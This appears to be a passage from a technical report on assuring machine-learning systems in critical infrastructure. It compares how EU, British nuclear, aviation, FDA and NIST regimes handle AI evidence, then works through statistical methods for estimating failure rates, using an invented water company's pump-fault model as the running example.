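Many systems will fall outside the duties at first. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. A private operator that bought a model in November 2027 might therefore never receive the documents that the Act would entitle it to a month later, though it can still ask for them in the contract. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies with up to about 750 staff can now use simplified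 technical documentation, subject to financial limits. The hazards at a pumping station are the same whatever the supplier's size, so the operator may have to run its own tests to make up for the missing information.

### Two proposals before Britain's nuclear regulator

British nuclear law sets the goals that operators must meet and leaves them to decide how. The operator writes a safety case to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the case. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, whereas the AI Act puts most of it on the supplier.

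ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies explored how this would work for AI. A regulatory sandbox lets both sides discuss a new technology before anyone applies to use it. The group examined two applications, based on proposals from four companies. Both used models that are trained on labelled images and then stay fixed, which makes them much easier to assess than a model that keeps learning.

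Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI to inspect radiographs of welds. A missed defect could let radioactive material leak. One AI component would look for defects, and another would decide which were acceptable. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. ONR reports a rough estimate that this could save £20 million on a typical new power station.

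The companies' target is a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence, which is the industry standard. This is a good example of a clear target because it gives both a failure rate and a confidence level. However, the training and test images contain no sound welds, so tests on them cannot directly show how many sound welds the AI would flag, or how much of the radiographers' time it would save as a result.

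The other application is nuclear waste, where Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services have proposed two tools. One would film drops of radioactive sludge, estimate how runny the sludge is from how the drops change shape, and advise staff how far to fill a storage skip. Its preliminary target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. This is harder to interpret than the weld target because it has no confidence level and it is unclear whether an occasional bad set would be acceptable. If the tool got each drop right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would still miss the target in about 3% of sets.

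The second waste tool would pick out particular items by sight, a job that people do now. The existing process sends no items to the wrong category of waste, and the companies want to work faster without introducing such errors. The AI detects about 80% of the items. A gamma detector, which contains no AI, would verify the radioactivity of the items the AI picked out. As described, this check could catch an item chosen by mistake but not one the AI had missed, so the companies would need another way to find the remaining 20%.

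### What the mock safety cases showed

For each application, the group drafted part of a mock assurance case around three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will keep meeting them. The pump company could use the same outline. It would need to justify its limit on missed faults, show that the model meets that limit at the company's own stations, and explain how it would notice if the model got worse. A supplier's test results mainly support the second claim.

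ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging, but the group worked from limited information, the report is not a formal regulatory position, and whether either application could meet its safety requirements would depend on the detailed design. ONR adds that an independent team would make any later decision about a real system.

A nuclear company has to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge a product for itself rather than rely on the supplier's word. ONR says that the skills to do this for AI are currently limited in the nuclear sector. The company needs knowledge of both AI and how a wrong answer could lead to harm on the site. It must also plan for the loss of skills as staff rely more on AI, particularly where people are supposed to make the final decision or take over if the AI is unavailable. The operator remains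 legally accountable even if a contractor does much of the work.

ONR expects that in the near term each application will need its own framework of evidence, proportionate to the AI's role and the risk. Good data may be hard to get because nuclear welds have few defects, which leaves few examples for a model to learn from. The companies may have to use data from elsewhere or create artificial examples, and should settle this when they first define the system. ONR also recommends deciding in advance which changes to a system would require new tests and how extensive those tests should be. If a company wants to use the same AI for a similar job elsewhere, it has to reassess the case, although what it learned the first time may speed up the work.

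AI fits most easily into existing safety cases when other steps in the process limit the effect of its mistakes, which ONR says was true of some of the proposals. ONR also suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them if experience shows they are unnecessary, as long as the system can fail safely in the meantime. For the water company, this would mean keeping inspections for a while and ending them station by station. The buildings and working arrangements have to allow for the strict controls from the start, because a plant designed for minimal checking may have no room for more checks.

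### Grading AI by autonomy and consequence

ONR also commissioned research from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes grading AI systems partly by how much they can do without a person. It rates the risk as low for systems that inform or advise, medium for those with limited control, and high for fully autonomous ones. These ratings are only starting points, since misleading advice to staff about a critical operation could still be very dangerous.

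A separate scale combines the effect of a failure with how easily anyone would detect it:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

Detectability matters because many wrong AI outputs look plausible. Anyone would notice a temperature reading of 5,000°C, but a "healthy" rating for a failing pump looks exactly like a correct one. The pump model would probably rate low on the autonomy scale and medium on the consequences scale.

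Adelard leaves the failure rate out of this scale because it may be very hard to estimate, especially for inputs unlike the training data. A model that missed 2% of faults would therefore get the same grade as one that missed 20%. The grade can help a regulator decide how much evidence to request, but somebody still has to estimate the failure rate before deciding that a system is good enough.

The route map then sets out four stages of deployment. Companies would begin with systems that pose minimal safety risk, such as those that predict maintenance needs or highlight important alarms. The second stage would add systems with a modest safety role whose mistakes conventional guards can contain. The third would add systems that are hard to monitor but whose failures would do tolerable harm, for example because the plant can move to a safe state. Safety-critical AI would come last, under tight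 constraints and only if the company could justify the risk. Adelard would try limited control before full autonomy.

A maintenance model belongs in the first stage only if the operator can demonstrate that it doesn't interfere with safety. The invented water company couldn't demonstrate this, because it relies on the model to keep serious outages within its limit. Its model therefore belongs in the second stage, even though it only gives advice.

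Adelard places the British industry near the start of this route, early in a first phase of research, and expects the first systems with AI components to be accepted for low-integrity uses in the second phase. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) adds that the lack of a full specification, which already limits what tests can show, also makes hazards very difficult to analyse. It recommends examining the whole system, including its people, before focusing on the AI component.

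This agrees closely with Bloomfield and Rushby's argument, but the agreement is not independent, because Bloomfield was lead author of the 2021 Adelard report that first set out the route map. ONR reports a similar conclusion from the new research, which found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but found many possible uses for AI combined with conventional technology.

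### An international exercise on monitoring a nuclear plant

Regulators from other countries have considered a use closer to the pump model. RegLab, an international sandbox run under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), devoted its first exercise to AI that monitors live data from a nuclear plant for signs of a problem. About 30 regulators, operators and technologists attended a workshop in Toronto in October 2025, according to the OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. They worked on a hypothetical case, so the exercise produced informed opinions about evidence but did not measure how well such a system performs.

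According to the OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to give reasons that people could measure and audit. But they concluded that explanations are not enough when the safety stakes are high, and that the plant would still need several independent barriers. This seems right, because a clear explanation can help an engineer find a mistake but cannot stop it from reaching the plant.

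The group also discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, which would use up some of the safety margin that protects against the AI's errors. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that, for high-stakes decisions like this, participants suggested checking AI outputs against fixed rules or a physics model, or using the AI only as a second opinion on conventional analysis. They also suggested independent checks of the data and tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions on which it was trained.

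The pump company could apply several of these ideas cheaply. For example, it could make the software report "no assessment" for any make of pump missing from the training data, and send a person to inspect those pumps. RegLab did not specify how good the data or explanations must be, but it recommended that working groups develop guidance, including standards for verifying AI.

### Aviation and medicine

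Aviation divides the work more strictly. A company seeking approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment produces the evidence, and the regulator examines it before the product enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

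The proposal builds on a concept paper that EASA issued in 2024. Applicants first define the conditions in which the AI will operate. They then show that the training and test data adequately represent those conditions, control and record the training process, and estimate how well the model will perform on new data. They must also retest the model on the equipment that will run it, because it can behave differently there. EASA calls this process learning assurance, and it replaces some of the evidence engineers would normally get by tracing each line of code to a requirement.

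Aviation also comes closest to setting a numerical limit on AI failures. An aircraft's safety assessment already limits how often each function may fail, and an AI component has to stay within the limit for its function, though there is no general accuracy threshold for AI. Testing alone can hardly show that an AI component meets the strictest of these limits, so applicants have a strong reason to use AI in less critical roles or surround it with other protection.

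In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the decision that the AI is meant to support. The guidance is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not cover AI that treats patients.

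The guidance has seven steps. A company states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. It then rates the risk by how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company plans how to establish that the model's output is credible, ideally discussing the plan with the FDA first. It carries out the plan, records the results and any departures from it, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

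In one FDA example, a model decides which patients in a trial are at low enough risk of a life-threatening reaction to be monitored as outpatients instead of in hospital. The model's risk is high because it is the only basis for the decision, and a patient it wrongly rated as low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of an injectable drug. An error could be serious, but the company also tests samples before releasing a batch, so the FDA rates the model's risk as medium.

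This approach would suit the pump company. The model has little influence during a trial in which crews keep inspecting, but a great deal once they stop. The FDA asks for confidence intervals around performance estimates but sets no minimum. If a model proves inadequate, the company can add other evidence, collect more data, introduce controls, change the model or give it a smaller role. Reducing its role may be much quicker than improving the model, but operators often overlook that option.

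### Guidance for US infrastructure

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act for infrastructure. The most relevant federal project is NIST's planned critical-infrastructure profile of its AI risk framework. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), the concept note that launched the profile, promises guidance on testing, predictable behaviour, and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. The profile should also help operators tell suppliers what they need in terms the suppliers can act on.

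That last aim could be valuable, because a small water company has little power to make a supplier answer its own questions. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse a widely used list of requirements. But NIST published the concept note four months before the AI Act's original deadline for high-risk systems, and appears not to have followed it with a draft. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, which reviewed NIST's recent AI work in October 2026, mentions no draft. NIST is also revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*.

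The framework is voluntary, so nobody has to produce evidence under it and NIST does not check whether an operator has followed it. The same is true of the CISA guidance on operational technology. A sector regulator or a customer could still require either one through its own rules or contracts.

### How far the regimes converge

Some evidence suggests that these regimes are converging. Their regulators ask about the AI's purpose, its training data and what happens after deployment, and they demand more when failure would do more harm. EU law also requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. In 2024, nuclear regulators from Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles and called for harmonised approaches (Kraev, 2024, *Nuclear Regulators Call For 'Right Balance Of Trust' With Human Operators*).

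Some of this agreement has a common origin. ONR helped write the 2024 principles, took part in RegLab, ran the British sandbox and paid for Adelard's research. Adelard's grading also extends a scheme from the joint principles. An operator that finds the same advice in all of these documents should therefore not count it as several independent confirmations.

A better test of convergence is whether evidence prepared for one regulator would satisfy another. Suppose the pump model's supplier compiled a technical file for the AI Act and declared that the model missed 2% of faults in its tests. A regulator like ONR would ask the water company to show that the figure applied to its own pumps and that the cut-outs would catch enough of the misses. A regulator like EASA would examine how the supplier had trained the model before allowing anyone to use it. A regulator like the FDA would focus on whether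 the company still had inspectors. The test data could be useful to all three, but none could accept the file without further evidence.

The regimes therefore agree on many of the topics that evidence should cover, but much less on who must be convinced or how good the evidence must be. A company that operates in several countries can save work by keeping one set of test results and records, but it will still need to write a separate argument for each regulator.

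### Who should decide what is good enough

There is a good case for letting operators choose the measures and thresholds, because the right threshold depends on the site. If the water company borrowed the nuclear industry's 90% detection target for welds, it could accept a model that missed 20 faults a year. If its cut-out failed on 10% of those, the company would have two serious outages a year, eight times its limit. The same misses would be expensive but cause no serious outages if the cut-out never failed. A single figure set by a regulator for all pump models would therefore be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

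Fixed rules can also be slow to write, as the EU's experience with harmonised standards suggests. ONR argues that goal-setting law can accommodate new technology better than a regime that has to wait for standards to mature. It overstates the evidence when it says the sandbox confirmed this advantage, because the project did not try the same proposals under a rules-based regime. ONR may also be biased towards its own framework.

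The objection is that operators may not know what evidence is enough. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes British regulators as saying, after a pilot sandbox in 2023, that there was little established good practice against which to judge AI. In 2026, ONR still describes good practice as emerging. Without it, a company may spend heavily on unnecessary tests, or do too little and find out only when the regulator rejects its case or something goes wrong. The uncertainty is probably hardest on small operators, which have fewer specialists and less money to spend on a failed application.

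Adelard found that the many published principles for trustworthy AI give very little detail on how to apply them, and recommends breaking them down into specific claims with the evidence expected for each. This would help because a regulator could not easily tell whether the companies' own targets in the ONR sandbox are equally demanding. One target is a detection rate with a stated confidence, another is a score out of three, and the last is to match a process that makes no errors.

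A reasonable compromise is for operators to choose the target failure rate and regulators to prescribe how to state it. The operator would have to give the rate, the confidence it needs, the conditions in which both apply, and how it derived them from the harm a failure could do. Regulators could then publish examples of cases they had accepted and rejected, with reasons, to guide later applicants. Until they do, an operator should agree its target and test plan with the regulator before collecting evidence, as the FDA encourages drug companies to do.

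| Regime | Evidence required | Who produces it | Who checks it | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for critical infrastructure (from December 2027) | Risk management, technical file, tests, instructions for use; logs and monitoring in service | Mainly the supplier; the operator for its own use | The supplier before sale; national authorities can investigate later | None in the Act; the supplier must define its own in advance |
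| British nuclear regulation | Safety case for a particular use on a particular site | The operator, with material from suppliers | The operator's own reviewers, then the nuclear regulator | None specific to AI; the operator proposes and justifies one |
| EASA proposal (November 2025) | Defined operating conditions, data quality, controlled training, tests of the installed model | The company seeking approval | The aviation regulator, before use | None for AI in general; the aircraft's safety assessment limits failures of each function |
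| FDA draft guidance for drugs (January 2025) | Plan and results showing that the model is credible for a stated role | The drug company | The FDA, when it reviews the evidence | None; estimates need confidence intervals |
| NIST infrastructure profile (concept note, April 2026) | Not yet settled; likely to include testing and requirements for suppliers | Operators and suppliers that choose to use it | Nobody, unless a regulator or contract requires it | None so far |

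## Estimating how often the system will fail

The water company has to plan for future failures, and a short calculation can estimate them from the number of failures in past test cases. The calculation depends on conditions that real test data often don't meet.

### How many successes a claim needs

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it handles n demands in a row without failing is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on one demand in 100 therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 100 demands without a failure, so a run of 100 without a failure is weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than one in 100.

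To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below p, a tester needs to see it pass n tests in a row, where n is large enough that a system failing at rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Claim to support | Demands needed without a failure, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
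| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free demands needed is always close to 3 divided by p, so a claim ten times as strict takes ten times as many demands. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs 473 demands, not 299, to support the first claim. If engineers retrain the model after a failure, they have a different model and must start counting from zero.

The invented water company has about 200 pump faults a year, so it would take a year and a half to see 299 faults and 15 years to see 2,995. A six-month trial at two stations would cover about five. A model that missed 10% of faults, as the crews do, would catch all five 59% of the time, while a model that missed half would do so 3% of the time. The trial could expose a useless model but couldn't show that a model was better than the inspections it would replace.

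### Where testing runs out

By the same formula, demonstrating the airliner target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years is lower because it covers only a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for someone who knows nothing else about a system, the chance that it will run for another t hours after s hours without failure is s ÷ (s + t). Even after a billion hours without failure, the chance of a second billion is therefore only one half.

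Testing many copies at once is still too slow to measure very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running continuously, it would take 114 years on average to see a single failure, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate well.

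Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

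According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its strictest safety integrity level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

Besides having easier targets, some infrastructure uses of AI receive inputs so rarely that tests can run much faster than real operation. Butler and Finelli calculate that even their extreme target would take only 16 days to test if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. They put little weight on this because aircraft controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and that rate can't be reduced. The pump model is closer to the once-a-month case, since a station has a fault about every ten weeks and a computer can replay the recording of one in seconds. The number of recorded faults will therefore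 limit the company's testing far more than time will.

### Twelve misses in 600 faults

In the invented example, the supplier tested the model on recordings of 600 past faults in other companies' pumps. It used none of these recordings in training. The model missed 12 of the faults, so the best single estimate of its miss rate is 12 ÷ 600, or 2%.

The true rate could be higher, because the model may have been lucky with these 600. The one-sided 95% upper bound shows how much higher. It is the miss rate at which a model would have only a 5% chance of missing 12 or fewer. Here it is about 3.2%, a rate at which the model would miss 19 on average.

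| | At the estimate of 2% | At the upper bound of 3.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed a year | 4 | 6.4 |
| Cost of misses a year | £200,000 | £320,000 |
| Serious outages a year, if the guard fails on 1% of misses | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| Highest guard failure rate that keeps outages within the limit | 6.25% | 3.9% |

The difference between a 2% and a 3.2% miss rate hardly matters for cost, because the company breaks even at 6%. It matters more for the temperature cut-outs. A company that planned around the 2% estimate could accept a cut-out that failed on 5% of misses. If the true miss rate were 3.2%, the company would then exceed its limit on serious outages.

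The larger the test, the closer the upper bound is to the estimate. One miss in 50 faults is also a 2% miss rate, but its upper bound is about 9%, almost as high as the crews' miss rate. For 120 misses in 6,000 faults, the upper bound is about 2.3%. An operator should therefore ask a supplier for the number of misses and the number of faults tested, since the percentage alone doesn't show how large the test was.

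### What the bound takes for granted

The 3.2% is valid only if the 600 cases are independent, the labels are correct, the company will run the same model the supplier tested, and the test faults resemble those the company's pumps will have.

Suppose the 600 recordings came from only 200 faults, with three recordings of each, and the model missed all three recordings of four faults. The report would still show 12 misses in 600. But because the model catches or misses all recordings of the same fault together, the upper bound should be calculated from the number of faults. With four misses in 200 faults, it rises to about 4.5%.

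Missing labels can also make the measured miss rate too low, because a test set contains only the faults that somebody found. Suppose the 600 faults in the test set were 90% of all those that occurred, and nobody linked the other 67 to a recording. Those 67 are likely to be the hardest to detect. If the model would have missed a third of them, its true miss rate would be about 5%.

Acting on the model's alarms can also make it hard to tell whether they were correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that when a car brakes and nothing happens, nobody knows whether it needed to brake. Likewise, a crew that replaces a bearing after an alarm will never see whether the pump would have failed, so somebody has to examine the old bearing and record what they find.

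A test result applies only to the version the supplier tested, including its alarm threshold. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates or changes in surroundings. The company should therefore write the version number beside the miss rate. Detecting gradual change while the system is in use is a separate task.

The last condition concerns the operational profile, which describes the situations the system will meet in service and how often each will occur. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testing against a profile properly is demanding because the profile has to be accurate, testers have to sample from it at random, and the test equipment has to reproduce the real surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody at the time knew how to predict its reliability in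 one environment from tests in a different one.

The miss rate can depend heavily on the mix of pumps. Suppose 30 of the 600 faults came from an old make of pump and the model missed six of them, or 20%. Its other six misses were among the 570 faults in newer pumps, a rate of about 1%. If the old make accounts for a quarter of the water company's faults, the company's expected miss rate is a quarter of 20% plus three quarters of 1%, or nearly 6%. The company would only just break even, although the model is the same and every figure in the supplier's report is correct.

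The company can do this calculation itself if the supplier breaks down the results by make. It should treat the answer as rough, because six misses in 30 is a small sample and the true rate for old pumps could be as high as 36%.

### A leak detector under new conditions

Research on pipelines shows how far a high accuracy score can fall. Studies of models that detect leaks from pressure signals have reported accuracy close to 100%. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026), Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues re-examined one such study from their own research programme. The data came from a six-metre loop of pipe carrying air and water, with two small holes that the researchers could open. Two sensors measured pressure twice a second. The researchers ran the loop at 15 combinations of air and water speed, for 30 seconds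 each with no leak, one leak and two leaks.

The original study tested its model on later parts of the same recordings it used for training, so the training data included every flow condition. Suleiman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.3% with that design. They then trained the model on 14 of the 15 conditions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each condition. Accuracy fell to 59.1%, while guessing at random among the three answers would be right about a third of the time. The model raised false alarms on 34.1% of the samples without a leak and missed 10.2% of those with one.

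To find the cause, the researchers changed one thing at a time. The original model had also received the air and water speeds as inputs. When they kept those inputs but still tested on unseen conditions, accuracy was 62.6%, so about 31 of the 34 lost percentage points came from how the original study had divided its data. Every type of model they tried lost accuracy in the same way, and so did models tested on a separate set of sound recordings from gas pipes.

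The recordings came from a laboratory rig, with only one for each combination of flow and leak, so the drop may be larger or smaller in working pipelines. The researchers also had to infer the flow condition for six of the 15, but that can't explain the result, because accuracy was even lower, at 50.9%, on the nine conditions with reliable labels.

The same mistake is easy to make with pumps. If the supplier puts one recording from a pump into the training data and another from the same pump into the test, the model can score well by recognising the pump. The company should ask the supplier to train the model on data from all but one customer, test it on that customer's data, and repeat this for each customer. The spread of results would give the company a better idea of what to expect at a new site than the average would.

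A University of Waterloo thesis, *Leak Detection and Localization in Water Distribution Networks*, introduces two scores for how well leak detectors carry over from one network to another, and applies them to more than 33,000 models with data from three real networks. Whether a model carries over matters most to small utilities. Daulat, Rokstad and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating the generalizability and transferability of water distribution deterioration models* that small utilities often have too little data to train a model that predicts pipe failures, so they depend on what others have learned elsewhere.

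### Combining tests with what engineers already know

The calculations so far use only the test results. Engineers usually know more, for example how a similar system performed or how carefully the supplier built this one. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. They start with a prior, which is an estimate, made before the test, of how likely each possible failure rate is, and update it with the results.

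A Bayesian calculation changes what "95% confident" means. In the earlier calculations, it meant that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well in the test. Here it means that, given the prior and the results, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is acceptable. People often misread the first kind of statement as the second.

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, require only the engineers' confidence that the system already meets some target, and a failure rate so low that the system could not plausibly beat it. Many priors fit these two inputs, and the method uses whichever gives the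 least support to the claim.

When a test produces no failures, the result is a short formula. Let c be the engineers' prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than g, and let b be the rate that they want to claim. After n demands without a failure, their confidence that the rate is below b is at least:

c(1 − g)^n ÷ [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − b)^n]

The most sceptical prior puts all the engineers' confidence at exactly g, the highest failure rate that still meets their target. It puts all their doubt just above b, the highest rate the claim allows, because a system that narrowly fails the claim is the hardest to tell apart from one that satisfies it.

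For the invented pumps, suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the model will miss at most 3.2% of faults at the company's own stations. They base this on the supplier's test and a check that the pumps are similar. They want 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 6%, the break-even rate. After 26 faults without a miss, the formula's numerator is 0.9 × 0.968^26, or 0.386. The denominator is 0.406, because it also includes 0.1 × 0.94^26, or 0.020, for the engineers' remaining 10% doubt. Dividing 0.386 by 0.406 gives 95%.

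| Prior confidence that the model misses no more than 3.2% | Faults without a miss needed for 95% confidence in fewer than 6% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26 |
| 80% | 54 |
| 50% | 101 |
| None used (the earlier formula) | 49 |

A strong prior nearly halves the amount of testing needed, while a weak one doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with driverless cars. A company that used no prior would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. If it started out 90% confident that its cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, it would need 69 million miles, compared with 476 million if it started out 10% confident.

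A single miss can erase this benefit. Suppose the pump model caught 26 faults and missed the 27th, and the engineers had set the floor at one miss in 1,000. Their confidence would drop from 95% to 42%. With that floor, the sceptical prior assumes that a good model would hardly ever miss, so one miss is strong evidence that the model isn't good. The model would have to catch another 54 faults in a row to restore 95% confidence, for a total of 81. Without a prior, the company could have made the same claim after 78 faults with one miss, so the prior would no longer reduce the amount of testing needed.

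### Whether the prior carries the conclusion

Critics can fairly object that the result depends mostly on the engineers' opinion. In the pump example, lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 50% makes the required test nearly four times as long. Littlewood and Strigini show that the problem gets much worse with strict targets. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test starts. Zhao and colleagues also show that no number of failure-free miles would support a failure rate lower than the one for which the engineers had stated their prior confidence.

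Defenders reply that the method makes the opinion visible. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the shape of the prior can introduce optimistic assumptions that nobody chose deliberately. This method expresses the opinion as a single statement that a regulator can challenge, and assumes the worst case for everything else. An assessor can also repeat the calculation with different priors to see whether the decision changes.

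That reply works well for modest targets. If the water company's engineers can't agree on whether their prior confidence should be 50% or 90%, they can run the model alongside the crews at all 40 stations for about six months and collect 101 faults. If the model misses none, all of the engineers will reach 95% confidence. For very strict targets, the objection still holds unless the prior is based on something more reliable than opinion. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on guards that contain no machine learning.

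Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The worst-case prior for one claim may not be the worst for another, so an assessor can't work out a safe prior once and reuse it for other claims.

A cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the records don't distinguish misses from false alarms. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows only that a system failed with one who also knows whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm. After one failure in a very long run, the better-informed assessor could need a thousand times as many further successes as the other to regain confidence. The water company should therefore log misses and false alarms separately from the first day.

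They also tested what happens when the assessor has some doubt that demands are independent. In their example, confidence rose at first as the run without failures grew longer, then fell towards zero, because a very long run may only mean that conditions stayed easy. A pump model might get through a dry summer without failing whether or not it could cope with a wet winter.

Bloomfield and Rushby still consider the method useful because it lets a company extend use in steps. They say that a run without failures justifies expecting another about ten times as long when engineers are 95% confident that the system has no faults. A company can start with a few installations and use each year without failures to justify the next, larger step. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety engineer Philip Koopman criticises this approach when it rests on tests and experience alone, but accepts it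 when there is good reason for confidence at the start. Koopman's point that early users bear more risk applies to pumps too. The first stations to give up inspections would rely on the weakest evidence, so the company should start with those where an overflow would do the least harm.

### Rare events, stress tests and simulated data

An average miss rate can hide poor performance in rare conditions, which may be the ones where a failure does the most harm. Suppose only six of the supplier's 600 faults happened during floods, and the model caught all six. Those six successes support only the claim that it misses fewer than 39% of faults in floods. More tests in dry weather won't improve that figure. The company would need flood recordings from other operators, or it could keep sending inspectors out when rivers are high.

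Stress tests use difficult cases to reveal how a system fails, and one convincing failure may be enough to reject a model or show that it needs a guard. But a stress test doesn't give a failure rate for normal service. If the model missed 10 of 50 difficult flood faults, its miss rate in that test would be 20%. If flood faults made up 3% of the company's faults and the 50 were typical of them, missed flood faults would add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, or about one missed fault a year. The company needs the operational profile to calculate this contribution from the test result.

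A good result from a stress test is hard to interpret. If a beam holds well above its normal load, an engineer can expect it to hold lighter loads too. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity, because particular combinations of events cause its failures. A model that works in a violent storm may still miss a slow leak on a quiet day. They regard stress testing mainly as a way to find faults.

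In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compare tests built around dangerous driving situations with ordinary miles on the road, and find that neither is better in every case. Difficult scenarios may reveal more faults, but if each fault would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years, fixing them all may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years. Ordinary driving tends to expose the frequent faults. They also note that testing every planned scenario still leaves the remaining risk unknown.

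Simulation can provide data on failures that no operator would want to happen in real equipment. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and simulated more than 10 billion, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). A pump supplier could simulate thousands of cracked shafts to compare versions of its model and find combinations of faults that the model can't handle.

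Counting simulated successes as real ones is risky. If the model caught 29,956 simulated faults in a row, the first formula would support a miss rate below one in 10,000, but only for faults like those in the simulator. Suppose 1% of real faults are of a kind the simulator's designers never thought of, and the model misses them all. Its true miss rate is then at least 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate. A longer simulation would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

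Zhao and colleagues say that the field still lacks rigorous ways to measure how closely a simulation matches reality, and propose comparing failure rates in simulated and real tests. The supplier could start by recreating the 600 recorded faults in its simulator. If the model missed 12 of the real recordings but caught every simulated copy, the simulator would be leaving out whatever made those 12 difficult, and its results should not count towards the miss rate.

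## Showing that predictions are consistent

The supplier's 12 misses in 600 faults came from one version of the pump model, run once with one set of settings. The water company would rely on the model for years, during which the supplier may retrain it, adjust its settings or move it to different computers. After each change, the model could still miss 2% of faults, but different ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that average accuracy does not show this. A system that always fails on the same tasks can score the same as one that fails at random, but people can only plan around failures they can predict.

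Consistency covers five separate questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

| Question | Test | Measure | What a poor result means for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same input give the same output? | Repeat the run and change nothing | Pairwise disagreement: the average share of cases on which two runs differ | One test run doesn't show what the system will do next time, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident |
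| Do reasonable configurations agree? | Vary settings on which competent people might differ | Disputed share: cases on which any configurations differ ÷ all cases | Some answers depend on a choice that nobody has justified |
| Do retrained models of equal accuracy agree? | Retrain with other data samples and settings, and keep the models that do about as well | Conflict ratio: for each case, the number of models in the minority ÷ all models | An equally good model would have decided the case differently, and the next version may |
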